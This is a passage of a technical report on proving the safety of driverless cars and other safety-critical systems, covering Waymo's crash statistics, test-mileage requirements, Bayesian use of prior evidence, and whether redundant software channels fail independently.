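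No other American operator publishes enough data for a similar calculation. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American car insurers' research institute. Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

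Crash counts alone mostly reflect fleet size. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures toward the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because one crash can involve two human drivers. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet as safe as human drivers would therefore look about 1.7 times as dangerous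 if its rate were compared with the human rate for crashes instead of crashed vehicles.

Waymo publishes percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the counts follow:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
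| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the last column are exact Poisson intervals, calculated as if the human rate were known. For three crashes, the lower limit is an average of 0.62, at which three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is an average of 8.8, at which three or fewer would occur with the same probability. Dividing both limits by 58 gives a range of 1% to 15% of the human rate.

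Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at IIHS, checked the claim independently with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes under manual driving. They then read the remaining 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The Waymo rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

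These distances can now be set against RAND's:

| Goal | Miles required | Waymo at 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Show a crash rate 20% below the human one | 65 million | Passed |
| Show an injury rate 20% below the human one | 161 million | Passed |
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths | 275 million | Failed, after two fatal crashes |
| The same, with two deaths allowed | 580 million | Not reached |
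| Show a death rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 2% of the distance |

Waymo needed far fewer than 161 million miles to show a difference in injuries, because the difference was about 80% rather than 20%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an early study by Waymo's researchers that found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles.

### What the record permits for deaths

Press and federal reports show two fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo up to June 2026. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, when an empty Waymo was among at least six vehicles in a collision that killed one person. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to the crash report filed with NHTSA, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right, and fell into the road. According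 to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, another car then hit him and drove off.

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give a best estimate of 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The exact Poisson interval for two events is 0.24 to 7.22, which corresponds to a rate between 0.09 and 2.7 per 100 million miles.

Teoh and colleagues provide the closest human comparison. In the urban areas they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The best estimate of Waymo's rate is a third of that, but the interval runs from 4% to 121% of the human rate, so the record is consistent with a fleet that is far safer than human drivers or one that is somewhat more dangerous. Compared with RAND's national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the best estimate is 68% of the human rate, with an interval from 8% to 244%.

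One more fatal crash can change the result. RAND's method requires only an upper bound on the fatal crash rate, and with two fatal crashes that bound falls below 2.2 per 100 million miles after 286 million miles. Waymo's fleet must have passed that distance in late July. In August a Waymo was involved in a crash in Dallas that killed a pedestrian, and with three fatal crashes the required distance is 352 million miles. Dallas is not among the five areas included in Waymo's published mileage, so a proper calculation would also have to add the miles driven there. Since nobody fixed the length of the test beforehand, stopping in late July to declare success would not have been valid.

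If Waymo's true death rate is half that of human drivers, its fleet must drive about 880 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is lower at all. At its mid-2026 pace, the fleet will reach that total in about three years. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to report deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries.

The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death cannot be used as a death rate. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 21 such crashes per 100 million miles, and comparing this with the human rate of fatal crashes implies that roughly one in ten is fatal. Waymo's table lists three such crashes of its own. If these include both fatal Waymo crashes, two of the three were fatal. With a true share of one in ten, at least two of three crashes would be fatal about 3% of the time. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's serious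 crashes are deadlier than those of human drivers, but they give no reason to assume that deaths have fallen by 95%.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three fatal crashes. Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused would therefore give zero in 271.3 million miles, with an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. The human rate would also have to count only deaths that the human driver caused. If human drivers were at fault in half of their fatal crashes, their rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as Waymo's upper bound.

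At RAND's average speed of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take 10.9 million hours. Even if no deaths are counted, the bound is 2.8 x 10^-7 per hour, still outside the ultra-reliable region. At the fleet's present pace, reaching a bound of 10^-9 would take more than 350 years.

### How much the human benchmark matters

For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human-driver rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, less than a fifth of that.

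Two adjustments explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68. This accounts for nearly the whole gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco it raises the figure only from 1.27 to 1.87, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where it drives, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area.

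Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below Waymo's own benchmark and 47% below the stricter IIHS benchmark. The IIHS comparison is unfair to Waymo because it compares the company's nearly complete crash reports with incomplete reports from human drivers.

RAND's national injury rate would be a worse benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways and leaves out unreported injuries. Compared with that rate, Waymo would look only slightly safer than human drivers.

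Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car safe, and that comparing it with how well people could drive is just as legitimate. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Insurance data allow a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims against Waymo than against drivers in general, and 90% fewer than against drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features.

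Waymo wrote that study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and Waymo's own staff wrote the main papers on its crash rates. The papers have passed peer review, and outsiders can match each crash to a federal report. The mileage is harder to check, and IIHS also had to get it from Waymo. But the difference in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo were overstating its mileage more than fivefold.

### Which crashes count

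All these rates count crashes regardless of fault, which mostly works against Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

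Another rule works in Waymo's favour. Its comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police records leave out vehicles that were not hit. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped for, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparison excludes this crash. Human drivers who cause such crashes and drive away are also left out of the statistics, but a car that tends to stop in odd places may cause them more often.

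Driverless cars also spend much of their time with no one inside who could be injured. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. Waymo answers that its airbag figures show a similar reduction, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Crash statistics are also a poor measure of a learned component's failure rate because they leave out the network's mistakes that remote staff or other parts of the system corrected. A Waymo vehicle, for example, can request information from a human agent when it encounters a confusing situation. This hardly affects the use of crash statistics to measure road safety, since passengers get the whole service, including its staff.

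### New software and new roads

The 271.3 million miles cover many software releases, so the combined record can only put a bound on their average failure rate. Waymo says that splitting the record would leave too little data for each release. This is less of a problem for injuries than it used to be, because a version that runs on the whole fleet for a month now drives about 17 million miles. Over that distance, a version with Waymo's average rate would have about 12 injury crashes, and one as dangerous as human drivers would have about 65, a difference that would be hard to miss. For deaths, a month of driving provides almost no evidence, because a version with the human rate of fatal crashes would have a 68% chance of having none in that time.

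Published totals also give a rough check on recent software versions. In Phoenix, Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles over the 68.6 million miles driven up to December 2025, and 0.56 over the 92.1 million driven up to June 2026. That implies about 12 crashes in the 23.5 million miles driven between those dates, or 0.5 per million, so there is no sign that the newer software is worse.

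Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, where the cars have had problems. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars behaved around construction sites. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered a construction zone, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). The department called the cars an immediate threat to public safety. Waymo could not have predicted or discovered this weakness from hundreds of millions of miles on city streets.

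### Airliners, whose safety shows only in retrospect

Airliners have a much longer record. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents in 1.97 billion flight hours since 1959, or 3.3 x 10^-7 per hour. Of those accidents, 31 happened in the last ten years. If the world's jets had flown as much in each of those years as they did in 2025, 78.3 million hours, the recent rate would be 4 x 10^-8 per hour. The true rate is somewhat higher because the pandemic cut traffic.

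Boeing's regional tables attribute five of the 31 accidents to the failure of a system, component or engine. That is a rate on the order of 10^-8 per hour, well below the total of 10^-7 that the British authority once allowed for all of Concorde's systems. The count excludes sabotage and accidents whose cause investigators have not yet determined, such as the loss of Air India Flight 171 in 2025.

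Even this record is too short to demonstrate that a single catastrophic failure condition meets the target. If a particular failure had never happened in the history of jet airliners, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 3.0 divided by 1.97 billion hours, or 1.5 x 10^-9 per hour.

A new aircraft type can still be one of the dangerous exceptions that Strigini described. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software acted on a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators had certified the aircraft under rules requiring that no single failure could cause a catastrophe.

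Boeing now reports 0.27 fatal hull losses (accidents that destroy the aircraft and kill someone) per million departures for the 737 MAX, compared with about 0.08 for the previous generation of the 737. The MAX has had two such losses, which at that rate implies about 7.4 million departures. At two hours per flight, roughly the average for all jets, the failure condition behind both losses has occurred more than once per ten million flight hours, over 100 times the limit of 10^-9 per hour.

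Yet the count alone does not prove that the MAX is worse than its predecessor. An aircraft with the older type's rate would have two or more fatal losses in 7.4 million departures about 12% of the time. The count also combines flights using the original software, which was in service for less than two years and caused both crashes, with flights using the corrected version, which account for most of the departures since. Investigators learned that the original design was dangerous by finding out why the aircraft had crashed.

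A new airliner type would have to make about 37 million departures without a fatal loss to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatal loss rate is no worse than the older 737's. That is five times as many departures as the 737 MAX has made in nine years. Regulators therefore have to approve a new airliner on other grounds and learn its accident rate afterwards.

Waymo likewise describes its crash statistics as a check after the fact, and says it uses other means to decide whether a release is ready before the cars carry passengers. In 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver. By Waymo's benchmark for the city, human drivers would have had 0.14 injury crashes on average over that distance. A fleet with five times that rate would have had about an even chance of finishing the year without an injury crash.

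## How far prior evidence reduces the testing needed

Regulators who approve a new airliner before it has an accident record rely on what they know about its design and its makers. The rule of three does not include such knowledge, because its only input is the length of the failure-free test. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor can include it by expressing their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updating it with the test results to get the posterior. The posterior gives the probability that the system meets its target. Many people misread the classical 95% confidence level as this probability.

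The fourth premise of the infeasibility argument is that no other evidence can make up for the testing that is infeasible. This premise would be false if prior evidence could shorten the test enough to make it feasible.

### Belief before and after a test

Littlewood and Strigini describe the assessor's prior with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The expected failure rate is a/b, roughly as if the assessor had already seen a failures in b hours. After t0 failure-free hours the expected rate falls to a/(b + t0), and the chance that the system survives a further t hours is

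((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a.

Littlewood and Strigini represent an assessor with no prior knowledge by treating all failure rates as equally likely (a = 1, b = 0). After t0 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is t0/(t0 + t). This is one half when t equals t0, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving another 10^9 hours, it must already have run for 10^9 hours without a failure.

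Real assessors do have prior knowledge, so Littlewood and Strigini also work backwards from a desired conclusion to the prior it requires. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude, after a system has run for 10^3 hours without failing, that its median time to failure is 10^6 hours, meaning it has an even chance of lasting that long. One prior that leads to this conclusion has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but it already gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting 10^6 hours. With a = 0.5, the prior chance has to be 49.9%. In both cases, the assessor must have been almost as confident before the test as after it.

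The test has a larger effect under other gamma priors. With b = 1 and a = 0.1003, the assessor initially gives the system a 25% chance of lasting 10^6 hours, and passing the test raises that to 50%. This assessor expects half of all such systems to fail within the first 1,000 hours, and half of the survivors to last 10^6 hours. Passing the test shows that the system is one of the survivors, but the belief about how long survivors last comes entirely from the prior.

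### The least favourable prior

The result can therefore depend on details of the prior that no assessor could justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed a method that avoids this problem, which later papers call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only one or two statements that they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this figure". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable conclusion after the test.

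A simple case shows how much prior confidence can help. Suppose an assessor has prior confidence q that a system will never fail dangerously, and says nothing about how the remaining probability, 1 - q, is distributed. The least favourable place for it is just above the target rate p. If the system had a much higher failure rate, it would probably have failed during the test, and if its rate were below p, it would meet the target. After t failure-free hours, the probability that the system meets its target is

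q / (q + (1 - q)e^(-pt)).

Setting this to 95% and solving for the test length gives

p x t = ln(19(1 - q)/q).

| Prior confidence q | p x t | Failure-free hours for 10^-7 | Failure-free hours for 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 7.5 x 10^7 | 7.5 x 10^9 (860,000 years) |
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.1 x 10^7 | 5.1 x 10^9 (590,000 years) |
| 50% | 2.9 | 2.9 x 10^7 | 2.9 x 10^9 (336,000 years) |
| 90% | 0.75 | 7.5 x 10^6 | 7.5 x 10^8 (85,000 years) |
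| 94% | 0.19 | 1.9 x 10^6 | 1.9 x 10^8 (22,000 years) |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system meets its target needs a test almost exactly as long as the rule of three gives, and one who starts out less confident needs a longer test. Starting at 90% cuts the test to a quarter of that length, which is still 85,000 years for a target of 10^-9. The test becomes much shorter only when the assessor's prior confidence is already close to the 95% that the test was meant to establish.

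A failure-free test of t hours multiplies the odds that the system meets its target by e^(pt), where p is the target failure rate per hour. Raising an assessor's confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1. If the target is 10^-9, ten million failure-free hours, roughly as long as Waymo's driverless cars had driven by mid-2026, multiply the odds by only 1.01. That would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.1%. To reach 95% after such a test, the assessor would have to start at 94.95%.

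Prior confidence is more useful for weaker targets. For a target of 10^-7 failures per hour, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 7.5 million hours of testing, which 10,000 units can complete in one month instead of four months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the method could make the testing of driverless vehicles feasible if confidence in them is already relatively high.

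### Confidence in a low failure rate

Few assessors would claim that a complex system never fails. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who will say only that the probability of failure on demand is below y, and who has a doubt of x about that claim. They ask what probability of failure this expert can safely use to calculate the risk of a whole plant.

British regulators faced this question when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Experts could not agree that the evidence for its protection software supported the required 10^-4 failures per demand. Regulators accepted 10^-3 instead, after a review of the whole plant showed this would be enough. At one stage the argument seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 10^-4 made it safe to treat 10^-3 as certain.

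Bishop and colleagues show that this step needs far more than reasonable confidence. In the least favourable case, the doubt x belongs to a system that fails on every demand, so the expert has to use a failure probability of

x + y - xy.

For this to be no more than 10^-3, an expert whose claim is 10^-4 must be 99.91% confident in it.

A short test can greatly reduce the failure probability that an expert must assume. An expert who is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most 5 x 10^-4 must assume 0.0105 before any testing, but only 0.000573 after 50 failure-free demands, because those demands rule out systems that fail all the time. Further failure-free demands never bring the figure below the original 5 x 10^-4 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. If 90 of the 99 percentage points are for a system with no faults,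 the figure after 1,000 failure-free demands is about 3 x 10^-5.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Their assessor has prior confidence θ that a car has reached its developers' engineering goal, ε deaths per mile, where ε is well below the rate p that the test should demonstrate. The distance without a death that gives 95% confidence is

ln(19(1 - θ)/θ) / (p - ε).

Here p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a car 100 times safer. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets this goal, the formula gives 69 million miles, the figure Strigini contrasted with RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it gives 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure.

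The saving is less impressive given the assumption behind it. Anyone who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is at least as safe as they are, so the 69 million miles only raise that confidence from 90% to 95%.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. If the question is how confident we can be that the failure rate is below p, the least favourable prior places the doubt just above p. If the question is what failure rate to expect, it places the doubt at a higher rate, which the test might still have missed but which would cause more failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that using the prior from one question to answer the other gives results that are too optimistic.

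### What one failure does to the argument

With a strong prior, one failure can greatly increase the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a car is nearly perfect, with as few as 10^-15 deaths per mile. This lower limit is meant to account for accidents such as a sudden tyre failure on a motorway. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not that good.

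If one death occurs during testing, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles before an assessor who was initially 90% confident that the car is as safe as human drivers can be 95% confident, compared with 435 million miles under RAND's method. If two deaths occur, the formula requires about 3 billion miles.

These distances depend heavily on the floor, which is the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible. If the assessor assumes that no car can be better than the engineering goal, the distance needed with one death falls to about 500 million miles. If the assessor allows the car to be perfect, no distance is enough, because a death rules out perfection and, under the least favourable prior, every imperfect car misses the target. Assessors therefore have to think about the floor, although it makes almost no difference while there have been no deaths.

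### Moving to a new city or a new version

Developers often have a long record from one city or software version and want to use it for another. If they know for certain that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one, all the old miles count. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calculates what happens when they are less sure. A car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and the assessor has the same 90% prior confidence in its engineering goal there. To show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers in city B, it needs the following distances:

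| Confidence that B is no more dangerous than A | Further miles without a death in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the car needs more miles in city B than in city A, because the assessor had direct prior confidence in the car's safety in city A, but for city B has only the comparison between the two cities.

More driving in city A does not remove this doubt, and eventually increases it. In the least favourable case, the car is almost perfect in city A but just misses the target in city B. A clean record in city A is no evidence against this case. As the record grows, it becomes stronger evidence for an almost perfect car than for one that merely meets the engineering goal, so the required distance in city B rises again. If the assessor is 80% sure of the comparison, that distance rises without limit.

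Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a similar limit in their example of a car moving from winter to summer driving. Dangerous combinations of conditions made up 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer, so they assumed with 90% confidence that summer was no worse. They also assumed, with 80% prior confidence, that the car failed in no more than one situation in 10,000. They calculated that 1,000 failure-free winter situations could replace only about 120 of the summer ones needed to show that the car failed in no more than one in 1,000 in summer, and that further winter driving added less and less.

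Developers can compare seasons using weather and traffic statistics. They have no such data for comparing a retrained network with its predecessor, although they could point to a history of successful updates. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for trusting a method that has always worked. If it has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is

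(n + 1)/(n + 2).

To be 99% confident that the next update does no harm, the developers need 98 earlier updates that did no harm. They also need to know that those updates were harmless, and at very low failure rates this requires testing each one for a long time.

### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations assume that each hour, mile or demand is an independent trial. Suppose a network gets 1% of images wrong in the long run, but after one error it has a 99.99% chance of getting the next image wrong. Its errors come in runs averaging 10,000 images, separated by error-free runs averaging 990,000. A test of 100,000 consecutive images then has about a 90% chance of containing no errors, whereas the chance would be practically zero if errors were independent.

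Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor is unsure whether trials are independent. Independence can be reasonable to assume for a protection system that rarely faces demands and returns to the same state after each one. It is harder to defend for a car, which may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change.

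Their follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that a failure-free test can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. At first, each success makes a bad system less likely. But a very long run without failures also fits an unreliable system whose failures come in rare clusters that the test happened to miss, and may fit it better than a good system that fails occasionally and independently. Under the least favourable prior, doubt about independence then grows until it outweighs everything else.

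Salako and Zhao conclude that an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence before testing starts, because otherwise even a perfect result is not enough. They also find cases in which assuming independence does no harm. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading the test over many separate drives, places and seasons, which makes them more likely to encounter a cluster.

### Incomplete operating records

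A record may also leave out what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene when a car plans a manoeuvre. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, but some logs record only that it was wrong.

Whether the log distinguishes missed dangers from false alarms can matter a great deal after one failure, though it makes no difference before then. Suppose an assessor thought the monitor was reliable because they believed it almost never misses dangers and its few errors are false alarms. If the log records that the monitor missed a danger, this is strong evidence against that belief, and the monitor is now more likely to be unreliable than reliable. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor can assume it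 was a false alarm and remain confident.

Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further failure-free decisions an assessor needs to regain 95% confidence after one failure. They used the same prior confidence and engineering goal as Zhao and colleagues, but per decision instead of per mile. After about 9 x 10^11 failure-free decisions and one failure of a known type, the assessor needs another 10^13 failure-free decisions. An assessor who ignores the type calculates that about 1,000 times fewer are needed. These figures assume that each of the two types of error has a small minimum probability. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the two types combined, confidence drops to zero after a failure of known type, and no further testing can restore it.

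An assessor with an incomplete log can still be cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest value.

The finding that a clean log needs no extra detail holds only if the log is complete. Salako and Muhammad assume that somebody has judged every decision correctly, and they leave wrong labels to future work. Unnoticed failures weaken both the conservative Bayesian result and the classical bound. The monitor's decisions are hard to judge in practice because, when it makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to reconstruct that in simulation.

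### Where strong confidence in a neural network could come from

Bishop and colleagues think experts can more easily defend a belief that a system has no faults than a belief that it has a tiny failure rate. An expert might say that a system does a simple job, has a simple design and has passed formal verification, so its developers may have got it completely right. The expert would find it harder to justify a claim that a system is too complex to be free of faults but almost certainly fails less than once in a billion hours.

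Large neural networks usually belong in the second group. There is no complete specification for recognizing pedestrians, and so no agreed standard by which a network for that task could be perfect. Developers also normally know from tests that their network makes errors. Salako and Muhammad therefore assume that a classifier's probability of error cannot fall below some small positive number. They cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made some errors. Some errors may be unavoidable, because if a person in a dark coat and a shadow produce the same pixels, no network can get both right every time.

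This does not rule out a network that never fails dangerously, because all its errors could be harmless or the rest of the system could correct them. But if an assessor gives that possibility a probability of 1% (q = 1%), the conservative calculation requires two and a half times as many hours as the rule of three.

A non-zero probability of perfection makes more sense for a small network with a precisely defined task. For example, a program can check the network in EASA's drone study against every entry in its lookup tables. If every entry matches, the remaining doubts are about the tables, inputs that fall between entries, and the computer that runs the network.

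For other networks, the assessor needs strong confidence in a low but non-zero failure rate. A development method's record of success could in principle provide it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 90% confidence that a ninth attempt will succeed after eight successes in eight attempts. But if success means a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour, the developers must already have demonstrated that rate for eight earlier networks. The new network must also closely resemble those eight, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software.

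*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* considers whether a reliability growth model could supply the prior. Forecasts made with 99% confidence would have to be correct about 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely checked the models at such high confidence levels. The logs would also need cleaning, because safety drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger and sometimes fail to notice danger.

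Zhao and colleagues therefore draw prior confidence mainly from the car's separate safety system, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. An assessor could base their confidence on how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to have no safety faults. That confidence supports a claim about the car only if the safety system can prevent an accident whenever the network makes a dangerous mistake. If the safety system relies on the network to detect pedestrians, it will not stop for one the network misses.

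## Redundant channels and the problem of showing that they fail independently

A separate safety system is a form of redundancy. Two or more channels do the same safety job, and the system fails dangerously only if they all fail together. Engineers hope that this makes a strict target testable, because each channel needs only a modest failure rate. Suppose two channels each fail on one demand in 10,000, and either one can make the system safe. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with a probability of 10^-4 x 10^-4, or 10^-8. At 95% confidence, demonstrating 10^-4 for one channel takes 30,000 failure-free demands, while demonstrating 10^-8 for the pair as a single system takes 300 million.

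Independent channels could reduce the test driving needed for driverless cars just as much. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, consider a limit on fatal perception errors of one-twentieth of the rate for human drivers in Germany, which they put at one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. A single perception system would have to drive 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident to show that it meets this limit. Two independent systems would need only about 260,000 kilometres each.

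Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, accept that assumption for hardware that wears out or breaks, if the parts have separate housings and power supplies. But design mistakes come from human reasoning, and separate housings do not stop two teams from making the same mistake.

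### The same versions, with and without independence

Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams from the same specification. Each version is wrong on one input in a million. The versions run once a second, and a voter outputs the majority result. The system therefore fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input, which is called a coincident failure.

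If the versions fail independently, the probability that a given pair fails on the same input is 10^-12. There are three pairs, so the system fails on about 3 x 10^-12 of its inputs. At 3,600 inputs an hour, that is about 1.08 x 10^-8 failures per hour, which is in the ultra-reliable region.

Without assuming that the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli can say only that the system's failure rate is between zero and about 10^-2 per hour. Their upper figure counts every error by any version as a system failure. The voter fails only when at least two versions are wrong, so the true maximum is half that, or 5.4 x 10^-3 per hour. This is still 500,000 times the rate for independent versions of the same reliability.

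A long test can easily miss the difference. In another of their examples, each version fails at 10^-5 per hour and coincident failures occur at 10^-7 per hour, more than 300 times as often as independence predicts. In a 100-year test, the expected number of coincident failures is 0.09, so the tester has a 92% chance of seeing none. In that time, the three versions fail about 26 times between them, and each time the other two outvote the faulty one. The tester might well conclude that the versions are independent and claim a failure rate of 3 x 10^-10 per hour.

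### Why the testing burden returns

Suppose the target failure rate is 10^-8 per hour and the first of two channels fails at 10^-4 per hour. The second channel may fail on at most one in 10,000 of the occasions when the first one fails. By the rule of three, demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 30,000 failures of the first channel, all of which the second channel handles correctly. In natural operation, that many failures would take 3 x 10^8 hours to occur, the same time needed to demonstrate the target with a failure-free test of the whole system.

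Choosing a worse first channel does not shorten the test. If it fails at 10^-2 per hour, its failures arrive 100 times as often, but the second channel must miss no more than one in a million of them. To show this, the tester needs to observe three million failures, which again takes 3 x 10^8 hours.

Testing the second channel on its own gives little evidence about whether it fails independently of the first, because it may work almost perfectly in ordinary conditions and still fail in the situations where the first fails. Testers could quickly cause 30,000 failures of the first channel by switching off its camera, but these would not be representative of the failures that matter. The second channel might work every time the camera is off and still miss the same pedestrians that the first channel misses when its camera is working.

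Butler and Finelli considered whether a mathematical model could predict coincident failures from quantities that testers can measure in a reasonable time. This is possible in theory, but to show that the model holds at very low failure rates, researchers would have to test many different multi-version systems for over 100,000 years each. Experiments can therefore disprove independence for fairly unreliable versions but cannot confirm it for ultra-reliable ones.

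### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

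Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right outputs on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such inputs, a figure calculated from the published test statistic. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.5, far above the 2.33 required.

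Some pairs gained nothing from redundancy. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely have shared no failures. A system with these two versions as its channels would have failed as often as the Virginia version alone.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that the faults were shared because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the students named much the same parts when asked what had given them trouble. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification,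 which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

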